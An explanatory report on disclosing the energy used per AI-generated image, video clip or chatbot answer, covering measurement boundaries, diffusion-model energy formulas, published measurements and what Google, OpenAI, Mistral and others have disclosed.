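# Disclosing the energy used per AI-generated image, video or answer as a policy instrument

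## What is a per-output energy figure, and why would anyone require one?

A per-output energy figure is the amount of electricity a generative AI model uses to produce one image, video clip or text answer. It is usually given in watt-hours, sometimes with the time the model took. A few companies have published such figures for their chatbots. Researchers and advocacy groups want to make publication a general practice or a legal duty, much as the European Union did with energy labels for household appliances in the 1990s.

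Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisement has become a common example in this debate. A team of five sorted through more than 70,000 generated clips in 30 days to make it, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists*. In its announcement, *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), the company named the two studios it had worked with and praised the control that the AI tools gave them, but did not mention energy. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the law in eleven jurisdictions, cites the 70,000 clips because nobody disclosed the computing or the energy behind them.

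An outsider can only estimate a range for the total. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) measured the energy use of seven open video models, whose weights anyone can download and run. At default settings, a clip took between 0.14 and about 415 watt-hours. For 70,000 clips, that comes to between about 10 and 29,000 kilowatt-hours. Ebert and colleagues put the average American household's electricity use at 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the low end would power one home for about eight hours and the high end for nearly three years.

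Even that range may miss the true number. Mondal reported in *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* that the studios used Sora, Veo 3 and Luma AI. These are closed models, available to customers only through a service, and none of them is among the seven. The team also generated still images before animating them, so the energy used for those images has to be added.

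Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, compares two estimates for the advertisement. One analyst estimated 70 megawatt-hours and 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Carbon Trust estimated 2.6 tonnes, assuming 90 watt-hours per clip. Nearly all of the difference comes from the energy per clip, which is about 1,000 watt-hours in the higher estimate. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of video models for data and received no substantive response.

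### Energy, power and time

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and its unit is the watt. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a device drawing one watt uses in an hour, equal to 3,600 joules. A kilowatt-hour is a thousand of these and a megawatt-hour a million. Energy is therefore average power multiplied by time:

energy (Wh) = average power (W) × time (s) ÷ 3,600

AI work uses most of its power on accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's computation. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google also builds its own, called TPUs. When Delavande and colleagues tested the smaller version of the video model WAN2.1, one GPU ran for 410 seconds and used 78.8 Wh per clip. That works out to an average draw of about 690 W, close to the chip's maximum of roughly 700 W.

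The 410 seconds are the clip's latency, the time from request to finished output. Latency nearly determines energy use when a chip runs at full power on a single job, but not on a live service, where one chip may work for many users at once. Having both numbers also lets readers spot inconsistencies that the energy figure alone would not reveal. For LTX-Video, another of the seven models, the same measurements give 3.16 Wh in 9.7 seconds. That implies an average draw of about 1,170 W from a chip that cannot draw much more than 700 W, so either one of the numbers is wrong or they cover different parts of the run.

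The processor and memory beside the GPU added about 12 Wh to each WAN2.1 clip, for a total of 90.5 Wh, which the Carbon Trust gives as 90. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Google gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its own data centres. In such a building, the 90.5 Wh would become about 99. So 79, 90 and 99 Wh are all defensible figures for the same clip. They differ in their measurement boundary, meaning the equipment and activities that each figure counts.

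### Typical and average outputs

A service produces millions of outputs that use very different amounts of energy, and a single published number has to summarise them. The median is the middle value, so half of all outputs use less energy and half use more. The mean is the total energy divided by the number of outputs. Suppose nine clips use 10 Wh each and a tenth, which is longer and sharper, uses 410 Wh. The median is 10 Wh and the mean is 50 Wh. The median is the better figure for a user who wants to know how much energy an ordinary clip uses, but multiplying it by ten gives a total of 100 Wh when the real total is 500 Wh.

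Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google's chatbot Gemini because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and those extremes change a good deal over time. The median is a reasonable description of a typical prompt but a poor basis for calculating totals. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the electricity behind AI use at Australian universities and found that the most energy-intensive 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of it. A university that multiplied a published "typical" figure by the number of prompts its staff and students typed would arrive at less than a third of the modelled total. The shortfall arises partly from this uneven energy use and partly because one visible prompt can trigger several further model calls. The mix of tasks in the model is an assumption,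 so the exact factor could well be different, but an underestimate is hard to avoid wherever a few outputs use far more energy than the rest. Video is probably such a case, since users often choose the length and resolution.

### From training to inference

In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues published the first scientific article to estimate the energy use and emissions of training, the process that builds a model. As the public took up generative AI, attention shifted from training to inference, which is running a finished model to produce outputs. A per-output figure normally covers only inference. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a study of energy disclosure to users, cites an estimate that inference accounts for 60% of AI's energy consumption.

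That share does not hold for every company. According to Ebert and colleagues, research and development took 64.5% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and final training runs took another 5.7%, leaving less than a third for everything else. So even a perfectly accurate energy figure for each ChatGPT answer would have left out most of the company's computing.

Developers meanwhile became less open about energy use. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at only 10% in 2022 and then fell, a decline they connect with the commercial rush after ChatGPT. They also examined a month of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, and found that 84% of usage went through models with neither energy data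 nor enough detail for an outsider to estimate their energy use.

Later counts are no better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, found that ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental information, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the image generator Midjourney. This finding concerns the impact of building models, which is presumably why Google is on the list even though it published a figure for prompts that year. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable models, carry any environmental figure.

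When companies don't publish energy figures, poorly sourced estimates can spread instead. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the claim that a query uses 3 Wh, or ten times as much as a Google search. They traced the claim to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI. Someone then combined the remark with a figure for web searches that Google had posted in 2009.

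### The building and the model

Companies that report their electricity use mostly report it for a building or for the whole firm. Facility-level disclosure gives a data centre's total consumption, while model-level disclosure gives the consumption of a particular model, either per output or per year.

The difference matters because very different activities can add up to the same total. Two data centres might each report using 10 gigawatt-hours (10 billion Wh) in a year. One could run a light model that produces 10 billion answers at 1 Wh each, while the other produces 100 million video clips at 100 Wh each. Their reports would be identical, though a clip takes 100 times as much energy as an answer. Ebert and colleagues make the same point with a data centre that runs efficient search and another that runs "reasoning" models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

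*Information is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) explains that PUE measures the efficiency of a data centre's cooling and power supply, not how well its computers use the electricity that reaches them. A data centre can therefore have an excellent PUE while running wasteful models. Company totals are even less specific. In Maksimov's example, Amazon could report a single figure that combines its data centres with its grocery stores and warehouses. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) similarly argues that data-centre statistics will remain ambiguous until technology companies reveal what share of the electricity goes to AI.

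Model-level figures have the opposite weakness. Google and the French developer Mistral have both published figures per prompt or per answer without saying how many they serve, and Ebert and colleagues object that such figures are hard to interpret on a larger scale. Calculating total electricity demand from a per-output figure requires the number of outputs.

### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

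Most advocates begin with how disclosure would help users. Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan (2026), in *The Energy and Environmental Footprint of AI*, argue that information has been central to environmental law for half a century, and that giving it to individual and corporate users can reduce AI's footprint without slowing the technology down. They have in mind users choosing between models, or between a large general model and a small one built for the task. Users currently have little reliable information for making that choice. When they entered the same query into four online footprint calculators, one estimate was more than 50 times as high as another.

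An approximate figure is enough for this purpose. If every developer left out cooling, the ranking of models would hardly change. But the clips being compared have to be similar. In the seven-model test, the 0.14 Wh clip had 16 frames at 512 by 512 pixels, while the 415 Wh clip had 81 frames at 1280 by 720, so their energy figures alone do not show which model is more efficient. Before choosing a model, a buyer would need figures for clips of the same length and resolution and roughly the same quality.

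Disclosure may also influence developers directly, even if few users read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind Maksimov's paper, expects companies to compete to lower their published figures, and compares the effect with that of fuel economy standards on carmakers. The comparison is a little generous, because those standards set a level that carmakers had to meet, while a duty to publish sets none. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that measurement directs engineering effort, provided that it covers everything the engineers can improve. For example, a figure that counted only the busy accelerators would not fall when a developer switched off idle machines. For competition to work, the figure therefore has to count energy use broadly, and it has to fall when the service becomes more efficient, not when the company picks an easier test.

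Forecasting and grid planning need different information. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects 6.7 to 12% by 2028. In May 2026 the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued its highest level of alert over how data centres behave as electricity customers. Maksimov describes a voltage disturbance in Virginia that led 60 data centres to disconnect at once, forcing operators to cut back power plants quickly to absorb the surplus. To prevent this, planners need to know how much power each site draws and how quickly that can change, which during training can be in under a second. Per-output figures don't contain this information, so Maksimov asks for facility-level reports that separate training from inference. Per-output figures could still help with longer-term demand forecasts, but only if they are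 averages reported with the number of outputs. These forecasts also depend on the absolute level of energy use, so an omission that would be harmless in a ranking would make the forecast wrong.

Finally, disclosure could provide the information needed for later rules, such as an efficiency grade, a tax or a minimum standard. When the 1973 oil embargo struck, the US federal government depended on voluntary industry reports and had no credible figures on which to base a policy, so Congress created the agencies that now collect them. Ebert and colleagues hold that laws on AI's environmental impact likewise depend on information about how companies actually run their models. A per-output figure would have to meet stricter requirements for these rules than for any of the other uses. Its definition would have to stay fixed from year to year while the models change, and a regulator would have to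 be able to check the number independently of the company.

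## What determines the energy and time needed for an image or a video?

Most of the image and video models that researchers have measured are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. The energy this takes depends mainly on the size of the output, the number of steps and the design of the network, and hardly at all on the wording of the prompt. A clip's energy use is therefore easier to predict than that of a chatbot answer, whose length nobody knows in advance.

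### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Delavande and colleagues studied in detail WAN2.1-1.3B, then the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face. Its text encoder first converts the prompt into 512 tokens, the units that the rest of the network works with. The encoder pads short prompts and cuts long ones to keep the number of tokens fixed.

The clip begins as random noise. To reduce computation, the model works on a compressed grid in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels over four frames. It then groups the cells into two-by-two blocks, called tokens, which each cover 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

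A transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots, then processes all the tokens and removes part of the noise. In each layer, self-attention first compares every token with every other token, which helps keep an object the same from one frame to the next. Cross-attention then compares the tokens with the prompt, and finally a smaller network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately.

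WAN2.1 generates a clip in 50 denoising steps by default. In each step, the transformer runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the model amplifies the difference between the two results so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doubles the transformer's computation.

After the last step, a decoder expands the compressed grid into full frames. The decoder runs once, while the transformer runs 100 times and accounts for more than 99% of the computation by the paper's formulas.

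### Counting the operations

The number of tokens, ℓ, follows from the number of frames T and from the height H and width W in pixels:

ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

WAN2.1's default clip has 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, which gives 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500 tokens. The work in each layer also depends on the network's width d, meaning how many numbers it uses to describe one token. Delavande and colleagues give d as 2,048 and the number of layers as 32. With m for the 512 prompt tokens, one layer needs the following number of additions and multiplications:

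| Part of the layer | Operations | Default clip |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 8ℓd² + 4ℓ²d | 50.5 trillion |
| Cross-attention | 4ℓd² + 4md² + 4ℓmd | 1.6 trillion |
| MLP | 16ℓd² | 5.1 trillion |

That makes about 57 trillion operations per layer. Multiplying by 32 layers, two runs per step and 50 steps gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations for the clip. The term 4ℓ²d, which comes from comparing every token with every other, makes up 84% of the total.

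The team ran the model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. Real programs reach only part of that speed, and the team puts the fraction at 0.456. The H100 draws about 700 W when fully busy. Time and energy are then:

latency (s) = operations ÷ (0.456 × 989 × 10¹²)

energy (Wh) = 700 × latency ÷ 3,600

For the default clip this gives 406 seconds and 79 Wh. The measured values were 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh.

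The team chose 0.456 to fit measurements from these same experiments, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the experiments do test whether a single constant works across very different settings, and it largely does. The team varied the resolution from 256 by 256 to 3520 by 1980 pixels, the length from 4 to 100 frames and the number of steps from 1 to 200. The average error in predicted energy was 11.6% for resolution, 6.6% for length and 1.9% for steps.

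The formula's constants also don't match the model's stated size. A transformer with 32 layers of width 2,048 and the parts listed above has about 2.1 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but the figure in the model's name is 1.3 billion. With 32 layers, 1.3 billion weights would imply a width of about 1,600 and roughly a quarter fewer operations. The fitted fraction would then drop from 0.456 to about 0.34, which would offset the lower operation count and leave the predicted times almost unchanged. The formula is still usable for WAN2.1, but 45.6% is not a reliable measure of how well the chip was working and should not be carried over to other models.

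### What happens when the settings change

The formula shows how much a user's choices matter. The rows below are predictions for the same model on the same chip, with only the setting in the first column changed from the default.

| Setting | Tokens | Time | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (1280×720, 81 frames, 50 steps) | 76,500 | 406 s | 79 Wh |
| 25 steps | 76,500 | 203 s | 40 Wh |
| 41 frames | 40,500 | 130 s | 25 Wh |
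| 161 frames | 148,500 | 1,410 s | 274 Wh |
| 832×480 pixels | 33,150 | 92 s | 18 Wh |
| 1920×1080 pixels | about 172,000 | 1,871 s | 364 Wh |

Energy rises in proportion to the number of steps and almost with the square of the number of frames or pixels. The 832×480 clip has 43% of the default's pixels but needs only 23% of the energy. Doubling the clip to 161 frames multiplies the work by about 3.5 rather than four, because part of the work grows only in proportion to the tokens and the token count does not quite double. The 161-frame figure is an extrapolation, as the longest clip tested had 100 frames.

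So "the energy per clip of WAN2.1" could mean 18 Wh or 364 Wh depending on resolution alone.

Commercial services already make much longer clips than those in the study. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of video models on scientific subjects, ran Google's Veo 3.1 for eight seconds at 24 frames a second, or 192 frames, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 for 15 seconds, or 360 frames. Both produced 1280 by 720 pixels. According to the formula, WAN2.1 would need nearly five times its default energy for the shorter clip and 16 times for the longer one. Closed models may well have a different design, and a service that makes a long clip in pieces would avoid much of the quadratic growth. Even so, multiplying the figure for an 81-frame clip by four or five, in proportion to the number of frames, is not a reliable way to estimate the energy for a 360-frame clip.

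Clips will probably keep getting longer and sharper. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same latency formula, scaled down for commercial software, to model the world's text-to-video services. In its main scenario, the average GPU energy per clip rises from 24.4 Wh in 2026 to 214 Wh in 2030. More pixels and longer clips alone would multiply it by about 21, but assumed efficiency gains reduce this to about nine. The exact figures depend on the team's own assumptions about quality and efficiency, but the scenario shows how a model's average output can take more energy even as the model becomes more efficient every year.

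### Seven models on one chip

To compare the models, Delavande and colleagues ran 50 prompts through each one at its default settings. For each prompt, they discarded two warm-up runs and measured five more. They used a single H100 with nothing else running on it. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the GPU energy divided by the time.

| Model | Clip | Steps | Time (s) | GPU energy (Wh) | With processor and memory (Wh) | Average GPU power (W) |
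|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | 1280×720, 81 frames | 50 | 1,875 | 359.7 | 415.1 | 691 |
| WAN2.1-1.3B | 1280×720, 81 frames | 50 | 410 | 78.8 | 90.5 | 692 |
| Mochi 1 | 848×480, 84 frames | 64 | 263 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 612 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 720×480, 49 frames | 50 | 124 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 627 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 720×480, 49 frames | 50 | 50.6 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 591 |
| LTX-Video | 704×512, 121 frames | 40 | 9.7 | 3.16 | 3.7 | 1,173 |
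| AnimateDiff | 512×512, 16 frames | 4 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 0.14 | 609 |

The highest total, for WAN2.1-14B, is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, for AnimateDiff. Part of the gap is due to output size, since a WAN2.1 clip contains about 18 times as many pixels across all its frames. But WAN2.1-14B also used about 170 times as much energy per pixel. Much of that difference is because WAN2.1 ran 50 steps and AnimateDiff ran only four.

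The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to its energy use. WAN2.1-14B has more than ten times as many weights as WAN2.1-1.3B but used only 4.6 times as much energy on an identical clip. This fits the formula, because the number of weights grows with the square of the network's width, while the dominant attention term grows only in proportion to the width. LTX-Video has about 13 billion weights but used about a twenty-fifth as much energy as WAN2.1-1.3B, for a clip with more but smaller frames.

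The amount of compression applied to the video before it reaches the transformer can matter more. The divisors of 16 in the token formula are a design choice. If WAN2.1 used 32 instead, the default clip would have a quarter of the tokens and the transformer would do less than a tenth of the computation, but the clip might look worse.

The study did not assess quality, so it cannot show whether the clip that took 415 Wh was better than the one that took 3.7 Wh. It also left out sound, which services such as Veo generate along with the picture. The team ran the public code without most of the optimisations that commercial operators use. The seven figures are therefore good evidence of how far models can differ, but weaker evidence of how much energy a clip from a commercial service takes.

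### Checking energy against time

Six of the seven models drew between about 590 and 690 W on average, just under the chip's limit. As already mentioned, LTX-Video is the exception, because its reported energy and time imply more power than an H100 can draw. The paper gives the energy to within 0.006 Wh and the time to within 0.01 seconds, but this small spread between runs only shows that the mistake is the same in every run.

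The memory figures suggest that LTX-Video's energy figure is probably sound and that its reported time of 9.7 seconds probably covers only about half of the run. The team estimated the memory's energy rather than measuring it, using a rule in its software, CodeCarbon, that amounts to a nearly constant power. Dividing memory energy by time gives about 38 W for five of the models and 42 W for AnimateDiff, whose tiny values are more affected by rounding, but 71 W for LTX-Video. If the memory's power was 38 W there too, its 0.19 Wh corresponds to a run of about 18 seconds. The GPU would then have averaged about 630 W, in line with the other models.

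On a live service, several chips may work on one clip. If eight H100s split the default WAN2.1 job perfectly, the clip would be ready in 51 seconds instead of 406 but would still use 79 Wh. A short wait may therefore mean an efficient model or a large number of chips. An outsider who wants to check a company's figures by dividing energy by time also needs to know how many chips worked on the clip and whether they were working on anything else.

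Batching (processing several requests together) complicates the check less for video than for text, because a single clip already keeps a chip busy. Coignion and colleagues cite measurements in which the energy per clip varied by only 3.3% when between one and four clips were generated at a time.

### Newer measurements of video

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the GPU energy used by image and video models on the H100 and its successor, the B200, with software closer to what commercial services run. At default settings, a video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules, or about 7 to 322 Wh. HunyuanVideo used the most. It made 129 frames at 720p and used about four times as much energy as WAN2.1-14B did at 832 by 480 pixels. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion weights, also used more than WAN2.1-14B, largely because its default frame is bigger.

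These results allow a rough check on the older study. A quarter of 322 Wh is about 80 Wh for WAN2.1-14B at 832 by 480. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for the same model at 1280 by 720, which scales down to 82 Wh using the ratio from the table of settings. The agreement is partly luck, because the chips and software differed and the factor of four is rounded. But two teams working separately got results of the same order of magnitude, and most of the apparent difference between 80 and 360 Wh comes from the resolution.

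A newer chip, the B200, saved little energy on video. When Chung and colleagues set the same time limit for the B200 and an older chip, the B200 typically used 4% less energy for video and 15% less for images.

Reducing the computation per step saves far more energy. *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (2026) reports 394 kilojoules, about 110 Wh, for denoising one WAN2.1-14B clip on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. Running part of the denoising on the smaller 1.3B version cut this to about 56 Wh. The same method saved only a little over 1 Wh per clip on models already trained to finish in very few steps, because those models already used much less energy.

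*Lights, Camera, Carbon* (2026), by Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni, gives the most recent figure for a commercial model, 102.1 Wh for an eight-second 720p clip from Seedance 1.5. Coignion and colleagues used this figure to adapt the WAN2.1 formula to commercial services. At 24 frames a second, the unadjusted formula would give about 380 Wh for such a clip, so they multiply its predictions by 0.279. They acknowledge that this factor depends on a single reported value. The factor could easily be different for another service. They give a factor of 0.084 for Veo 3, which would mean it uses less than a third of Seedance's energy for the same clip.

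Averages across such different studies are of little use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives 124 Wh as the reference value for a short clip, but this is the median of only three estimates, which range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. The median of all nine video estimates in the database is 29 Wh.

The meaning of a figure can also change easily when others repeat it, as happened with the 944 Wh. *MIT Technology Review* published this figure in 2025, as 3.4 megajoules, for a five-second CogVideoX clip. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as GPU energy. Bahi describes it as GPU energy that the journalists had already doubled to allow for the rest of the server. By Bahi's account, the chip used half as much energy as the review implies.

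### Energy per image

The best-known figure for image generation is 2.9 Wh per image, an average that Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell published in 2024. The models it covers are now old, and later measurements show wide differences in energy use that such an average hides.

In *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four models on an A100 GPU and varied the resolution, the number of steps and the guidance. They counted only the energy the GPU used above its idle level. The table gives their results in watt-hours per image, with guidance on and the usual 16-bit number format.

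| Model | Weights | 512×512, 50 steps | 1024×1024, 20 steps | 1024×1024, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.9 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.09 |
| Flux.1 dev | 12 billion | 1.41 | 1.73 | 4.28 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 1.12 | 1.46 | 3.58 |

Across all the settings tested, Qwen-Image used between 0.051 and 3.58 Wh per image, a 70-fold range on the same chip. The low end is a 256 by 256 image made in ten steps without guidance. As with video, energy is nearly proportional to the number of steps, and guidance roughly doubles it for the three newer models. Some models are trained to imitate guidance in a single run, which avoids the extra computation. Switching Flux from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had an even larger effect, multiplying its energy use by seven to eight.

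Resolution affects energy use less for images than for video. Going from 512 by 512 to 1024 by 1024 quadruples the pixels, and in these tests it multiplied the energy by between 3.0 and 3.7. If the quadratic rule for video applied, the factor would be close to 16. The operation counts for WAN2.1 explain the difference. Comparing tokens with one another takes up more than half of the work only when the number of tokens exceeds about seven times the network's width, or about 14,000 tokens for WAN2.1. A video can easily have 76,500 tokens, but a 1024 by 1024 image has only 4,096, so most of the work for an image still grows in proportion to the pixels.

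The effect of resolution on energy use also varies by model. In *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, and included the processor and memory in the measurement. The same fourfold increase in pixels multiplied energy use by 4.75 for Lumina and by 1.5 for a fast version of Flux, but did not change it for the PixArt models (a ratio of 1.00). This suggests that PixArt does the same amount of work at both sizes, so the finished file's resolution is not always the resolution at which the model worked.

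In this study, the median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh, for a model designed to finish in a few steps, to 4.08 Wh, for Lumina. Prompt length had no statistically significant effect on energy use, and neither did prompt content in a preliminary test. Compressing the models' weights to 8-bit numbers saves memory, but it increased the energy used by most of the models, in one case by about 65%.

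Unlike the video study, this one also compared quality, using a standard score for how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs. A fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 had the best score and was among the lower-energy models. Lumina had the worst score and used the most energy. The test was a little unfair to Lumina, because its developers tuned it for images of at least 1024 by 1024 pixels and it performs badly at 512 by 512. Automatic scores are only a rough substitute for human judgement, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a model that uses less energy must produce worse pictures.

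For image models too, the number of denoising steps can affect energy use more than model size does. Chung and colleagues found that energy use varied 20-fold between image models at default settings. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion weights and 50 steps, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion weights and 28 steps.

A video is often said to take about 30 times as much energy as an image. Delavande and colleagues obtained this ratio by dividing the roughly 90 Wh used for the default WAN2.1 clip by the 2.9 Wh average per image from 2024. Based on the medians that Bertazzini and colleagues measured, the same clip takes as much energy as 22 images from Lumina or about 1,050 from the model that used the least energy.

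## What have AI companies published so far?

The measurements above come almost entirely from researchers who ran open models. The companies behind closed services could measure real outputs, but they have published very little. For text, Google has released a measured figure, Microsoft has released a modelled one, and OpenAI's chief executive has mentioned a figure without explaining the method behind it. The French developer Mistral reports carbon and water but not energy. No major developer appears to have published an energy figure for images or video.

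### Images and video

Carbon Trust found in June 2026 that the leading developers of video generators disclose neither energy use nor emissions, whether for training or for making clips. The evidence for image generators is less direct. Google left images and video out of its study of Gemini's energy use, as Axios reported in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), and the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that Midjourney disclosed no key environmental information. A smaller image company may have published a figure that few people noticed.

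Google has, however, announced that users created over 40 million videos with Veo 3 in seven weeks, according to Futurism's *Kee the Microwave Running*. Making 40 million videos would take 0.4 gigawatt-hours at 10 Wh each, or 4 gigawatt-hours at 100 Wh each. For text, by contrast, Google published the energy per prompt but not the number of prompts.

The closest thing to an official figure for video comes from Synthesia, which sells videos of computer-generated presenters, and it covers only carbon emissions. In *Sustainability and AI video*, a post on the company's website, Verten (2025) reports total emissions of 1.459 tonnes, including business travel, and an output of 136,120 hours of video for 2023 and 2024. That works out to about 0.18 grams per minute of video. Verten names no outside reviewer.

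The total is surprisingly small. At 410 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the American average that Carbon Trust uses, 1.459 tonnes corresponds to about 3,560 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a single H100 at full power for seven months. Verten writes that the data centres run mostly on renewable energy, so the carbon accounts probably leave out much of the electricity. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a minute of video takes, especially for models like Veo, which generate whole scenes.

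Carbon Trust suggests several reasons for the developers' silence, though these are not the developers' own explanations. A company that rents its computing may not have energy data from the data centres. Companies may also fear that they will be compared unfairly with competitors who use other methods, or that the press will take a number out of context.

### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

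Google's 0.24 Wh is the best-documented energy figure from any company. Elsworth and colleagues identified all the language models behind the Gemini app, including those that only classify or route requests, and the machines that ran them. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, multiplied it by running time and by PUE, and divided the result by the number of prompts. For May 2025, the median text prompt came to 0.24 Wh:

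| Part | Energy (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory in the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for traffic peaks and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The boundary excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

The same paper contains a much lower figure, 0.10 Wh, which Google calculated to show what a narrower method would give. Counting only active AI chips lowers the result from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. The rest of the reduction comes from using only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a laboratory test on busy machines. In its blog post, Google attributes the lower figure only to counting active chips, and calls it "an optimistic scenario at best".

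Google's "median" is also unusual. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure is not the median energy use of individual prompts.

Suppose one model handles 60% of prompts at an average of 0.2 Wh and a second handles the other 40% at an average of 2 Wh. The published figure would be 0.2 Wh, while the mean would be 0.92 Wh. If the second model's share rose to 51%, the published figure would rise to 2 Wh, while the mean would rise to about 1.1 Wh.

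This affects how to read Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. The claim implies about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, well above the widely criticised 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of machines. But the median falls if the middle prompt moves from a large model to a small one, just as it would if the large model became more efficient. The paper lists smaller models among the likely causes but doesn't give their share. Switching to a smaller model does save energy, but the 33-fold fall doesn't mean that the same model now does the same work with a thirty-third of the electricity.

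Google acknowledged that no outside party had verified its data on the energy used by a Gemini prompt, according to ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy*.

The figure is also getting old. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no new figure per prompt, and according to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report repeats the 33-fold reduction. If energy per prompt can change that much in twelve months, a number from May 2025 is weak evidence about a prompt in December 2026. People still use it because they have nothing newer, as Adolf (2026) did in October in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*.

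### OpenAI's 0.34 watt-hours

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned in parentheses in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not say which models or equipment the number covered, when the company had measured it, or whether "average" meant the mean. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number after years of guesses but noted how much information was missing.

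It is also unclear what counts as a query. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out that ChatGPT also writes code and makes images. If one query in fifty produced an image at 2.9 Wh, the 2024 average mentioned earlier, images would add almost 0.06 Wh to the mean energy per query.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the number since. Its help page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025, last updated in June 2026) cites an estimate of about 0.3 Wh by the research group Epoch AI instead of the chief executive's figure. The company also acknowledges that it has not yet published energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4.

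### Mistral's carbon and water

In July 2025, Mistral AI published the results of a life-cycle study, which counts impacts from the manufacture of hardware onwards. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer (about 300 words) from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. It also gives a figure for the depletion of metals and other materials, but does not give energy use in watt-hours.

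Readers cannot calculate the electricity used per answer from Mistral's carbon figure of 1.14 grams, because Mistral did not publish the share from making hardware or the carbon intensity of its electricity with the result. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at 410 grams per kilowatt-hour, the answer would have used 2.8 Wh. If half came from making the hardware, it would have used 1.4 Wh. With cleaner electricity, at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, and no hardware share, it would have used 11.4 Wh.

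The consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency took part in Mistral's study, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Carbone 4 says the study used real data from models in operation. Mistral calls the result a first approximation, partly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of the impacts of making GPUs.

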